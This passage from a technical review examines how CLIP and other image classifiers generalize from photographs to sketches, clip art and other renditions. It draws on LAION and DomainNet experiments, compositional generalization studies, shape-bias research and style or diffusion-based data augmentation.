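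Some of the 17.81% may come from drawings that the filter missed. This leakage matters more than its small share suggests, because models trained on many photographs were found to need few renditions. A few hundred thousand drawings among 57 million photographs might raise accuracy by several points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could estimate the effect by adding known numbers of renditions at that scale, starting with perhaps 100,000, and extrapolating the accuracy curve back toward zero renditions.

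The transfer from photographs to renditions is therefore real but weak, and its exact size is uncertain. CLIP can recognize sketches, and the word "illusion" applies instead to the belief that its full score reflected such transfer.

The result also doesn't overturn the 2023 study's measurements. Deleting the images most similar to the test sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 5.4 points, while deleting nearly all renditions lowered it by more than half. These findings can both be true if CLIP needs drawings in its training data but doesn't need ones that closely resemble the test sketches.

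### Unequal mixes of objects

Sorting LAION by style also changes the mix of objects, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for. For example, triceratops is an ImageNet category, but nearly all pictures of one are renditions, apart from photographs of skeletons and models. A CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural may therefore fail on a drawing of a triceratops because it has hardly trained on the animal in any form, rather than because it cannot generalize across styles.

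Few categories are as extreme as this, and the LAION-Natural model's normal accuracy on photographs suggests that it can recognize most of the tested objects. But average accuracy on photographs could hide poor recognition of objects that people draw more often than they photograph. The LAION-Mix runs can't rule this out either, because adding renditions back to the training data also adds back the objects they show.

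A smaller, more tightly controlled experiment supports the main result. Kempf and colleagues varied the styles in the training data while keeping the distribution of object categories and the size of the training set comparable. A CLIP model trained almost entirely on natural images reached 19.5% on sketches, against 44.3% for one whose training data also included sketches of the tested objects and several other styles. The ratio is 0.44, close to the 0.45 in the larger experiment. The close match is probably a coincidence, since the two experiments used training sets of very different sizes and tested different categories. But because both of Kempf and colleagues' models were trained on the same object categories, missing objects can't easily explain a drop this large.

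### Other architectures and larger scale

All the CLIP models in the LAION experiment share one small architecture. A different image network, or a much larger one, might make better use of the shapes in photographs. Kempf and colleagues mainly used a ResNet-50, but they repeated their experiments with a small vision transformer, a Swin-T, and a different training objective, SigLIP. They also changed the base collection of natural images, from about half a million to about 10 million. The results were consistent across these changes. But none of these networks is large by the standards of web-trained models, so the effect of model size remains open.

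The largest training set in the LAION experiment is about a seventh the size of OpenAI's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conjecture that their result also holds for larger sets, because the ratio was stable as the training set grew from 16 to 57 million images. They also cite earlier studies, including one by Fang and colleagues, which found that effective robustness depends on which images a training set contains rather than how many. It is reasonable to expect a large gap at larger scale on these grounds, but doing so means extrapolating from a range in which the largest set is only 3.5 times the size of the smallest.

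The ratio is unlikely to stay at 0.4. OpenAI's best CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R, and 0.4 times that is 36%, slightly less than the roughly 38% scored by the ImageNet network that matched it on ordinary photographs. A large model trained on hundreds of millions of web photographs would be unlikely to do worse than that network. The average ratio on the standard test sets, 0.54, would give a more plausible 48%. Another reason to expect a higher ratio is that a model trained with renditions has little room to improve once it nears 90%, while a model trained on photographs alone can keep gaining. Even at 48%, the photograph-only model would be 41 points behind, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the ratio being constant.

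Testing this directly would take a lot of computation. The LAION project trained about 28 CLIP models in some 8,000 hours of A100 GPU time, or nearly 300 hours per model, and training a larger network on billions of images would take many times that.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* tries to make an existing CLIP model forget a domain instead of retraining it from scratch. The method attaches a small classifier to the image network and trains the classifier to tell DomainNet images from random noise, while training the image network to make the two indistinguishable. At the same time, CLIP continues to train on 595,000 ordinary captioned images so that it keeps its other abilities. The comparison model received only the training on captioned images.

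| Test set | Additional training only | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 31.5% | 30.7% |

Accuracy fell by 11.7 points on DomainNet's sketches but by less than one point on ImageNet-Sketch. If the model had lost its general ability to recognize sketches, both should have fallen sharply. It seems instead to have lost some of its ability to recognize DomainNet's images specifically, including photographs. Unlearning of this kind takes much less compute than retraining, but it isn't equivalent to training a model without sketches, so these figures add little to the evidence from LAION-Natural.

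The LAION experiment also removes renditions of every object at once. It shows that CLIP needs renditions in its training data to do well on renditions, but it doesn't show whether CLIP needs a drawing of a violin to recognize a drawn violin. Drawings of other things, together with photographs of violins, might be enough.

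## Recognizing known objects in styles they were never shown in

Suppose a model trains on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, and then has to classify a sketch of a dog. Compositional generalization means correctly classifying new pairings like this, where the object and the style each appeared in training but never together. In domain generalization, the test style is missing from training entirely, so the model would have to classify the sketched dog without having trained on any sketches.

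Training on LAION-Natural tests domain generalization. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' earlier pruning experiment (2023) did not determine whether CLIP generalizes compositionally. Kempf and colleagues tested this with training sets small enough to control.

### Four training mixtures and one test

DomainNet shows 345 categories in photographs and five other styles. The team set aside 15 varied categories for testing, including banana, lion, saxophone and traffic light. Every training set starts from a base of ImageNet photographs with their Flickr captions, plus DomainNet's own photographs of all the categories. With sketches as the test style, the four mixtures are:

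- photographs only
- photographs and the four other styles (clip art, paintings, infographics and quick drawings) in all 345 categories, but no sketches
- photographs and sketches of the 330 categories that are not in the test
- photographs, the four other styles, and sketches of the 330 categories

The team also trained models on data that included sketches of the 15 tested categories, to see how well a model could do with direct training.

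Every model is tested on the same sketches of the 15 categories and chooses among all 345 names for each sketch, so random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. The training sets for a given test style have about the same number of images. DomainNet has no captions, so the team wrote them from templates, half of which name the style ("a sketch of a lion") while the rest don't ("an image of a lion").

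### How much of the gap closes without sketches of the tested objects

In a further variant, Kempf and colleagues replaced the sketches of the 330 categories with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, using only objects that are not among the 345 possible answers. These are the accuracies on sketches of the 15 tested categories:

| Sketches in the training data | Without other styles | With four other styles |
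|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| The 330 untested categories | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Objects not among the possible answers | 27.1% | 36.9% |
| All 345 categories, including those tested | 50.3% | 44.3% |

Training on photographs alone gives 19.5%, and training on the other styles and sketches of every category gives 44.3%, a gap of 24.8 points. Adding the other styles without any sketches closes 10.6 points of that gap, or about 43%. Also adding sketches of objects outside the answer list closes 17.4 points in total, or about 70%. Only sketches of the tested objects close the remaining 7.4 points.

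These percentages depend on the chosen upper bound. The model trained only on photographs and sketches of all 345 categories reached 50.3%, probably because a training set of fixed size can include more sketches when it contains no paintings or clip art. With 50.3% as the upper bound, the same two steps close 34% and 56% of the gap.

The other styles cover all 345 categories, so the model had trained on clip-art and painted lions before it had to name a sketched one. The 43% therefore doesn't measure transfer from photographs to drawings either. Under the broad definition that treats all renditions as one domain, the model had already trained on the test domain.

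The model that scored 27.1% corresponds more closely to the cats-and-dogs question. It trained on photographs of the tested objects and sketches of other things, with no added drawings of the tested objects in any style. It scored 7.6 points higher than the model trained on photographs alone, closing about a quarter of the gap to 50.3%. CLIP can therefore combine a known object with a known style, but much less reliably than it recognizes a pairing it has trained on.

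The other styles helped to very different degrees. When Kempf and colleagues added them one at a time, clip art and paintings did most to improve accuracy on sketches, while infographics and quick drawings did little or slightly lowered it. Sketches in turn were the most useful addition for recognizing clip art. The same experiment with each style as the test gave these accuracies:

| Test style | Photographs only | Other styles | Other styles and 330 categories of the test style | Other styles and all 345 categories |
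|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 28.1% | 44.3% |
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Quick drawings | 0.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 51.5% |

Training on more styles made little difference to recognizing objects in paintings, perhaps because many paintings keep enough photographic detail for a model trained on photographs to recognize the objects. Added styles helped a lot only when they resembled the test style, so the general claim that diverse training data produce generalization is too broad.

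### When sketches of other objects don't help

Adding sketches of 330 kinds of object to the training data did not clearly make the model better at recognizing sketches in general. Accuracy went from 19.5% to 19.2% when the training data left out the other styles, and from 30.1% to 28.1% when it included them. These differences are close to the variation between training runs, and with the SigLIP training objective, adding the sketches slightly raised accuracy when the other styles were included. The harm was clearer in some other cases. Adding clip art of the 330 categories to the photographs lowered accuracy on clip art from 20.3% to 17.1%. When the base dataset was CC12M, a set of about 10 million web images, adding sketches of the 330 categories lowered accuracy on sketches from 48.3% to 41.7%.

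Kempf and colleagues suspect that a model can take a shortcut by learning that a sketch always shows one of the 330 categories it has trained on in sketch form. This is true of all the added training sketches but none of the test sketches, so the model may label a sketched lion as another animal on the answer list. Training sketches of objects outside the answer list can't cause this error, because the model can't answer with their names.

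The substitution alone doesn't prove the explanation, since ImageNet-Sketch also differs from DomainNet's sketches in source and in the objects it covers. The team therefore kept the ImageNet-Sketch images in the training data and gradually removed the 330 categories. With two exceptions, each reduction improved accuracy on the 15 tested categories. The problem also affects ordinary classifiers, which are trained on category labels instead of captions. They scored 27.4% when trained on the other styles alone, 22.2% with sketches of the 330 categories added, and 30.1% with sketches of unlisted objects added instead.

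Research on zero-shot learning, where a classifier has to name categories for which it had no training images, had already found a similar bias. *Generalised Zero-Shot Learning with Domain Classification* (2019) describes a bias toward the categories seen in training as the main difficulty when both seen and unseen categories are possible answers. Offering only the unseen names removes that difficulty. If CLIP did well under the same restriction, choosing among only the 15 tested names, that would mean it had learned about sketches from those of the 330 categories and the bias had hidden the benefit.

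### Why quick drawings fail

DomainNet's quick drawings are rough doodles of a few lines. A CLIP model trained on data that included the other styles and quick drawings from 330 categories correctly classified 50.7% of quick drawings from those categories, but only 1.7% of those from the other 15. The doodles therefore have enough detail to be recognized, but almost none of the model's ability to recognize them carried over to categories with no quick drawings in the training data.

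Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Quick drawings look so different from other images that the model might place them near words such as "doodle" and away from other pictures of the same object. Its final image embeddings did form a separate cluster for quick drawings. The team then retrained CLIP with captions that never named the style, and the embeddings of quick drawings moved closer to those of other styles. But this did not improve accuracy, which fell to 0.7% on the 15 categories and 46.2% on the 330.

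The researchers next looked at how the network arrives at those embeddings. They used center kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether a network arranges the categories in the same way in two styles. For each style, they averaged the network's activity over the images of each category and computed how similar every category is to every other, which gives one matrix per style. If K and L are the matrices for quick drawings and paintings, then

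CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC measures how far two such matrices agree. A high value means that categories that lie close together in one style also lie close together in the other. Quick drawings had the lowest alignment with other styles in the intermediate layers, and the difference was wider for the 15 categories missing from training.

The team also compared circuits, the groups of connected neurons that contribute most to a particular answer. To find the circuit for painted dogs, for example, they estimated how much the score for "dog" would change if each neuron's activity were set to zero. They kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. They then compared the circuits for the same category in different styles. One measure of similarity is the number of neurons in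 both circuits divided by the number in either. Another, the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, also accounts for connections by repeatedly adding the labels of a neuron's neighbors to its own label and counting matches. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, quick drawings scored 0.218 and the other styles 0.268 on average.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalization requires the network to process different styles with shared intermediate features and circuits. If a network has a separate circuit for quick drawings, that circuit can learn the 330 categories during training, but it cannot use what the network learned about lions from photographs. This explanation fits the accuracies well. It also fits the circuit similarity, which was almost as low for the 330 categories as for the 15 (0.218 against 0.211), since a separate circuit is enough for categories the model has trained on in that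 style.

The evidence is still only correlational and comes largely from one unusual style. Quick drawings might activate different neurons simply because they look different, and infographics, at 0.246, were also below average. To show that sharing causes generalization, researchers would have to make a network share more of its circuitry between styles and check whether accuracy on the missing categories rises.

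A separate analysis looked at styles where generalization works better, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set, many of which people can interpret. Models trained on other styles as well as photographs shared more of their most important features between styles than models trained only on photographs, by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. The analysis used models based on CC12M because the autoencoder found poor features in the main models. The added styles had improved the CC12M models' accuracy on sketches by only about three points.

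### Reconciling the two LAION experiments

Compositional generalization could explain why CLIP kept about 89% of its accuracy on sketches after the training images most similar to them were deleted, but only about half of its accuracy on renditions after training on photographs alone (LAION-Natural). Kempf and colleagues liken the pruned LAION-200M to their training mixture of several styles, which includes sketches of other objects but not the tested ones, and the full LAION-200M to their upper bound. Their own models reached 83% of the upper bound's accuracy with that mixture (36.9% versus 44.3%) and 44% of it with photographs alone. On this reading, CLIP combined the sketches of many objects that remained in the pruned LAION with photographs of the tested objects, which it could not do with LAION-Natural because that dataset had no sketches.

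The small experiment is an imperfect analogy for pruned LAION, because its training data contained no sketches of the tested objects, while pruned LAION could still contain less similar drawings of them. If CLIP learned from those drawings directly, the pruning result would not require compositional generalization. Under either explanation, direct learning or compositional generalization, performance would fall slightly after pruning and much more after removing all renditions.

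Kempf and colleagues therefore write only that compositional generalization could be the key contributor, and that further analysis must rule out other factors. To test which account is right, someone could choose 100 ImageNet categories, delete every rendition of them from LAION-200M, and keep all other renditions and all photographs. If CLIP trained on the remaining images could still recognize drawings in those 100 categories, it would be combining objects and styles. However, a search for these renditions among 200 million images would miss some.

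A few missed drawings might have little effect on the result. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of the 15 tested categories to the training data in steps, from 5% of those available to all of them, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added. Accuracy on quick drawings, however, rose steeply with the first additions.

### Frequencies of single concepts

Other researchers have looked for signs of composition in CLIP models trained on ordinary web data by counting how often each concept appears in the training set. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* reports that accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency, across 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections. The study counted a training image as containing a concept only if the caption mentioned it and an automatic tagger found it in the image. The same pattern appeared in models trained on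 30 million synthetic images, which had a very different mix of concepts.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every training set. The study collected new test photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet, though the gap appeared to narrow as models got larger.

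A model that can combine objects and styles it learned separately needs many images of violins and many sketches to recognize a sketched violin, but few of those sketches have to show violins. Without this ability, it would need many examples of every object in every style, and even LAION would be too small to provide them.

### Frequencies of combinations

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested this for pairs and larger groups of objects. They took two standard collections of captioned photographs, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, in which a model has to find the right photograph for a caption or the right caption for a photograph. For each CLIP model, they selected the examples whose objects all occurred in its training data but never all in the same training image. They summarized the frequencies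 of the n objects by their geometric mean,

f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n).

A pair in which one object has a million examples and the other has 100 gets the same value as a pair with 10,000 examples each, so a rare object lowers the value of the combination.

CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for photographs, and slightly worse when searching for captions. In both cases, f_avg predicted success on the new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns about each object separately and can recombine them.

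Two features of the method make this result look stronger than it is. An image counts as showing two objects together only if its caption mentions both, and many captions leave out things in the background, so some of the "new" combinations were probably in the training images. A search also counts as successful if the right item is among the top ten, and CLIP may manage that by recognizing only the most distinctive object.

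The opposite conclusion comes from Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They measured how often two words appear together in LAION-400M captions compared with what chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))].

If 1% of captions mention a violin and 1% mention a beach, 0.01% would mention both if the words occurred independently. If the actual share is lower, the pair has negative pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI corrects for how common each word is, so a low value means an unusual pairing rather than a rare object.

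Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the most unusual pairings than for the 5% with the most usual. A much larger model reduced this gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. The image generator may draw unusual scenes less well, which could account for part of the effect. But when Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of another thing into real ImageNet photographs, they still found a gap of 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs cut that gap to 1 point but hardly helped on the generated images.

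These findings conflict less than they seem to. Wiedemer and colleagues compared combinations that occur in the training data with combinations that don't, while Qu and Xie compared the extremes of a wide range. CLIP can often recognize an object in an unfamiliar combination and still be less accurate than it is on familiar ones. Good retrieval also doesn't prove that a model connects the right things with each other. Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, studied a model that matches first-person kitchen videos with descriptions such as "cut onion". The model retrieved videos better when the verb and noun appeared together more often in its training data, even after correcting for the frequency of each word. But it was no better at telling "cut onion" from "wash onion" when the pairs were more frequent.

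CLIP struggles with binding, or connecting attributes with the right objects, in scenes with several objects. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) found that CLIP's binding method does not generalize to unseen combinations, although similar models trained from scratch on synthetic scenes became nearly perfect once they had trained on enough different combinations. A sketch of a single dog avoids this problem because the style can belong to only one object. Wiedemer and colleagues think their result may extend to single-object cases like this, but they counted only physical objects because styles are harder to tag automatically.

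### Adding an object to a style

A simple geometric picture shows how a model could recognize a combination it has never trained on. Suppose the embedding of a sketched dog is the sum of a part for the object and a part for the style:

z = u_dog + u_sketch.

The score for a category name with text embedding w is then w · u_dog + w · u_sketch. If u_sketch is at right angles to the differences between objects, it favors no name, and a sketched dog is classified the same way as a photographed one. Under the shortcut that Kempf and colleagues propose, u_sketch would instead point toward the names of the categories that have sketches in the training data.

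In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved that, under idealized conditions, a model must have this structure to generalize to all combinations from any suitable training set. They found that in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, sums of separate parts explained about 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the embeddings, where 100% would be a perfect fit. Models that fit this structure better also classified unseen combinations more accurately. The test images were mostly synthetic shapes, objects and animals, so the figures don't measure how well CLIP separates objects from artistic styles.

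*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, examined what kind of training data produces this structure. The team trained networks to name two properties of an image, such as shape and color, while withholding some of the combinations. When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one training combination, using up to four times as many training images made little difference, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones. Training on more of the possible combinations helped a great deal. When training covered more than about three-quarters of them, the embeddings became nearly additive and accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets.

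Image generators follow a similar pattern. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) held the number of training images fixed and found that a wider range of combinations improved results more than extra examples of each one. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), training on fewer combinations raised accuracy on familiar ones, because the models had fewer to learn, but lowered it on new ones.

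Some combinations are much more common than others in web collections. Uselis and colleagues (2025) report that most adjective-noun pairings never occur in LAION-400M's captions, and they give "melted apple" as an example of a plausible pairing that is rare or missing. More images from the same sources would mostly repeat the common pairings, so filling the gaps probably requires choosing or making images that show the missing ones.

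## Style augmentation and synthetic renditions as added coverage

Data augmentation can supply images that a training set lacks by altering the ones it has. Simple alterations include cropping a photograph or flipping it left to right, and the altered copy keeps the original's label. If the alteration makes photographs look like paintings, a model can train on painted-looking violins even if nobody has collected paintings of violins. Higher accuracy on renditions could then mean that the model generalizes better from photographs, or that its training data now include something close to renditions.

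### Repainting ImageNet

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced the best-known dataset of this kind, Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting from a collection of 79,434, and kept the photograph's label. Their method, a fast form of style transfer, treats style as a matter of simple statistics inside a neural network. The network turns the photograph into a stack of feature maps, each of which records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. If a map X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the painting's corresponding map has mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′, style transfer replaces X with

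X′ = σ′ (X − μ)/σ + μ′.

A second network turns the altered maps back into a picture. The patterns in the maps stay in place, so the picture mostly keeps its outlines but takes its texture from the painting. Because the painting is chosen at random, a dog may appear in dots or in broad brushstrokes, and its texture no longer indicates its category.

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to make networks rely on shape because they suspected that ImageNet networks rely mainly on texture. To measure this, they made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

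shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture).

People had a shape bias of 96%, compared with 22% for a standard ResNet-50. Training the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias to 81%. It also made the network more robust to almost every distortion tested, except blur. The researchers attributed this robustness to the network's use of shape.

### Gains on ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much style transfer helps on real renditions. They compared it with AugMix, which randomly combines simple operations such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colors, and with their own method, DeepAugment. DeepAugment passes each photograph through a network that normally outputs a picture much like its input, such as one that increases resolution. It randomly disrupts the network by setting some of its values to zero, flipping their signs or rearranging them.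 The output still shows the object, but with strange colors and textures.

| Training | Photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| with pretraining on about 14 million labeled images | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| with AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% |
| with style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% |
| with DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% |
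| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2% | 41.3% |

Style transfer added 5.4 points of accuracy on ImageNet-R, and DeepAugment added 6.1, or 10.7 together with AugMix. Accuracy on photographs of the same 200 categories barely changed, so better classification overall does not explain the gains. Pretraining on ten times as many labeled images added only 1.1 points on ImageNet-R, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the amount of data matters less than its kind.

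The gains are still modest. A larger network gained 5.2 points without any of these augmentations, and the best version of CLIP scored 88.9%. Part of the remaining gap may have little to do with texture. *CNS-Bench* (2025) points out that ImageNet-R also contains large changes in shape and perspective. Changing the texture of a photograph won't give a dog the huge head and two legs it might have in a cartoon.

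### Shape bias as an explanation

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the gains to a weaker reliance on natural texture. If that is right, any training that makes a network rely more on shape should help similarly, even if the training images look nothing like the test images. If the augmented images instead help because they resemble the test images, the gain should depend on how close the resemblance is.

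Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues raised shape bias without painting styles in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They ran an edge detector over photographs from 20 ImageNet categories, then trained a ResNet-18 on both the photographs and the resulting black-and-white outlines, called edge maps. They tested it on 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost.

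| Added training images | Shape answers, of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 79.0% |

Edge maps increased shape bias more than stylized photographs did, but made the network slightly worse on corrupted photographs. The blended images gave the highest accuracy but a fairly low shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that shape bias is a byproduct. Using other ImageNet photographs as the source of style worked nearly as well as using paintings.

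This is good evidence against shape bias as the cause of robustness to corruptions, but it may not apply to drawings, which differ from photographs in other ways than blurred photographs do. The study's closest test to renditions is accuracy on edge maps of new photographs. The network trained on ordinary photographs scored 18.5%, the one trained on stylized photographs 48.6%, and the one trained on edge maps 77.9%. Stylization therefore helped a lot with line pictures that were absent from training, though training directly on edge maps helped much more. The 30-point gain from stylization is consistent with both explanations. The network may have learned to use outlines, or some of the paintings may have given photographs the heavy lines and flat areas of a drawing.

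The network may not need to learn new shape features. In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on photographs and fine-tuned only the scale and offset of each feature map on stylized images. Out of 400 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, the number it classified by shape rose from 63 to 130. The team infers that the network had already learned shape features but gave them little weight. This would help explain why CLIP models trained on many photographs need few renditions to do well on renditions.

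In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested the link to renditions more directly with 48 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods. Shape bias did not predict generalization overall. Among networks trained without deliberately perturbed images, however, it correlated moderately with average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a set of stylized photographs. The correlation is hard to interpret because some of the networks had trained on stylized photographs, which make up one of the three tests. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that training a ResNet-50 with 100 million additional Flickr images did not increase its shape bias, which was 21% with or without them.

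Training on sketches does seem to increase shape bias. *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023) reports a shape bias of 46% for a network trained to match photographs with sketches, compared with 29% for one trained with a similar objective on ImageNet photographs alone. Shape bias and coverage can therefore overlap as explanations, since sketches in the training data may improve accuracy on sketches partly by making the network rely on shape.

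Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that the pictures with conflicting cues measure texture bias properly. The added texture fills the background as well as the object, which they say gives texture an unfair advantage. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them toward shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a fine grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts.

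The smoothing was mild, though, and by the team's own measures it left about half of the fine texture, whereas a line drawing may have none. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores only 24.1% on ImageNet-Sketch according to Gavrikov and Keuper, so the 80% doesn't indicate how well networks handle drawings. The 80% result still makes "the network learned shape" too vague an explanation, because a network can use the outline of an ear without using the outline of the whole dog.

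### Similarity between augmentations and test images

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested whether augmentations help because they resemble the test. They needed a distance between ways of altering an image rather than between images. Let φ(x) be a trained network's embedding of image x. They describe an alteration t by the average change it makes to the embedding,

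f(t) = average over x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)].

The distance from a set of augmentations A to a corruption is then

d = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − c̄‖,

where c̄ is the average of f over random instances of the corruption. Like s_test, this looks only for the nearest match and ignores how common such matches are.

To justify this choice, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. Errors stayed low until the share of noisy images in the mixture was almost zero. A few close matches were enough, so the average distance between the augmentations and the test images predicted error poorly.

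They then trained networks on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, using each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Some of the helpful resemblances were not obvious in advance. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, so an augmentation scheme with shifts prepares a network for blur even without including blur.

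If similarity explains the gains, they should be smaller on dissimilar corruptions. The team created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in the usual ImageNet benchmark. They used settings at which an ordinary network has about the same error rate on the new corruptions (57.7%) as on the old ones (58.1%). The table gives the reduction in error compared with that network, in percentage points.

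| Augmentation | Usual corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain from augmentation shrank on the new corruptions. These don't seem to be harder in general, because five networks that owed little of their robustness to augmentation showed no consistent decline. Much of the apparent general robustness was therefore robustness to corruptions similar to the augmentations. But DeepAugment kept more than half of its gain, which suggests that broad augmentation also helps against corruptions it doesn't closely match, or at least that it resembles a wider range of corruptions.

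The result for Stylized-ImageNet is harder to interpret. Mintun and colleagues say their distance measure doesn't cover methods as complex as style transfer, and Stylized-ImageNet's gain may have shrunk because the new set has fewer corruptions with fine, regular patterns. They also didn't test renditions. Someone could do so by measuring how close stylized or DeepAugment images come to each style in ImageNet-R, then checking whether accuracy improves most on the closest styles. Until then, the argument that style augmentation helps with renditions because the augmented images resemble them rests largely on an analogy with corruptions.

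### Renditions from text-to-image models

Text-to-image models can produce a much closer match, because a user can ask for a sketch of a lion. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using these models when real images are scarce. Most of the methods add noise to a real photograph, then use the model to remove it, guided by a written prompt. More noise leaves less of the original and allows more variety. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the standard setting was five synthetic images per real one.

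For DomainNet, the team trained classifiers on 6,900 real photographs, 20 from each of the 345 categories. Diff-Mix was the best method in most styles. It starts with a photograph of one object and replaces that object with another, so the new object appears against an unusual background. DiffuseMix keeps part of the original photograph in every picture.

| Test style | Real photographs only | With DiffuseMix | With Diff-Mix |
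|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 24.5% | 32.4% | 49.7% |
| Clip art | 6.4% | 10.5% | 31.6% |
| Paintings | 6.0% | 10.7% | 24.7% |
| Sketches | 2.3% | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Infographics | 1.6% | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| Quick drawings | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% |

Diff-Mix also doubled accuracy on photographs, so some of the improvement is general, as might be expected with only twenty photographs per category. But accuracy on sketches rose from 9% to 50% of the accuracy on photographs, so the synthetic images also helped with sketches specifically.

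Li, Shi and colleagues present this as generalization to styles completely unseen in training. The classifier did not train on DomainNet's own drawings, but the team had changed the prompts to name a style as well as an object. If the generator follows such a prompt, the classifier trains on synthetic sketches of lions. By the definition used for CLIP, this is domain contamination, which the researchers introduced on purpose.

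*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) had earlier shown the same effect of prompts at a larger scale. It trained classifiers only on images from Muse, a text-to-image model. With enough images, these classifiers did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than classifiers trained on real ImageNet photographs. The advantage grew when the prompts came from OpenAI's list of 80 phrasings for CLIP, although accuracy on ordinary photographs then improved more slowly with scale. That list includes phrases for sketches, cartoons, graffiti, embroidery and origami, and Hendrycks and colleagues had used nearly the same words to search for ImageNet-R's pictures. The prompts probably helped by adding images in the test styles to the training data.

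### Coverage inherited from the generator

Stable Diffusion learned to generate sketches by training on LAION-2B, which contains millions of sketches from the web. On this view, a classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's images gains coverage from those sketches indirectly, even if its own training set contains none of them.

The results on quick drawings fit this account. Synthetic images raised accuracy to about 5% at best, while the CLIP model that Kempf and colleagues trained on real quick drawings of every category reached 51.5%. Li, Shi and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion has learned clip art, paintings and sketches better and can't produce images close to such simple line drawings. But they didn't count the quick drawings in Stable Diffusion's training data, so the link to coverage is an inference.

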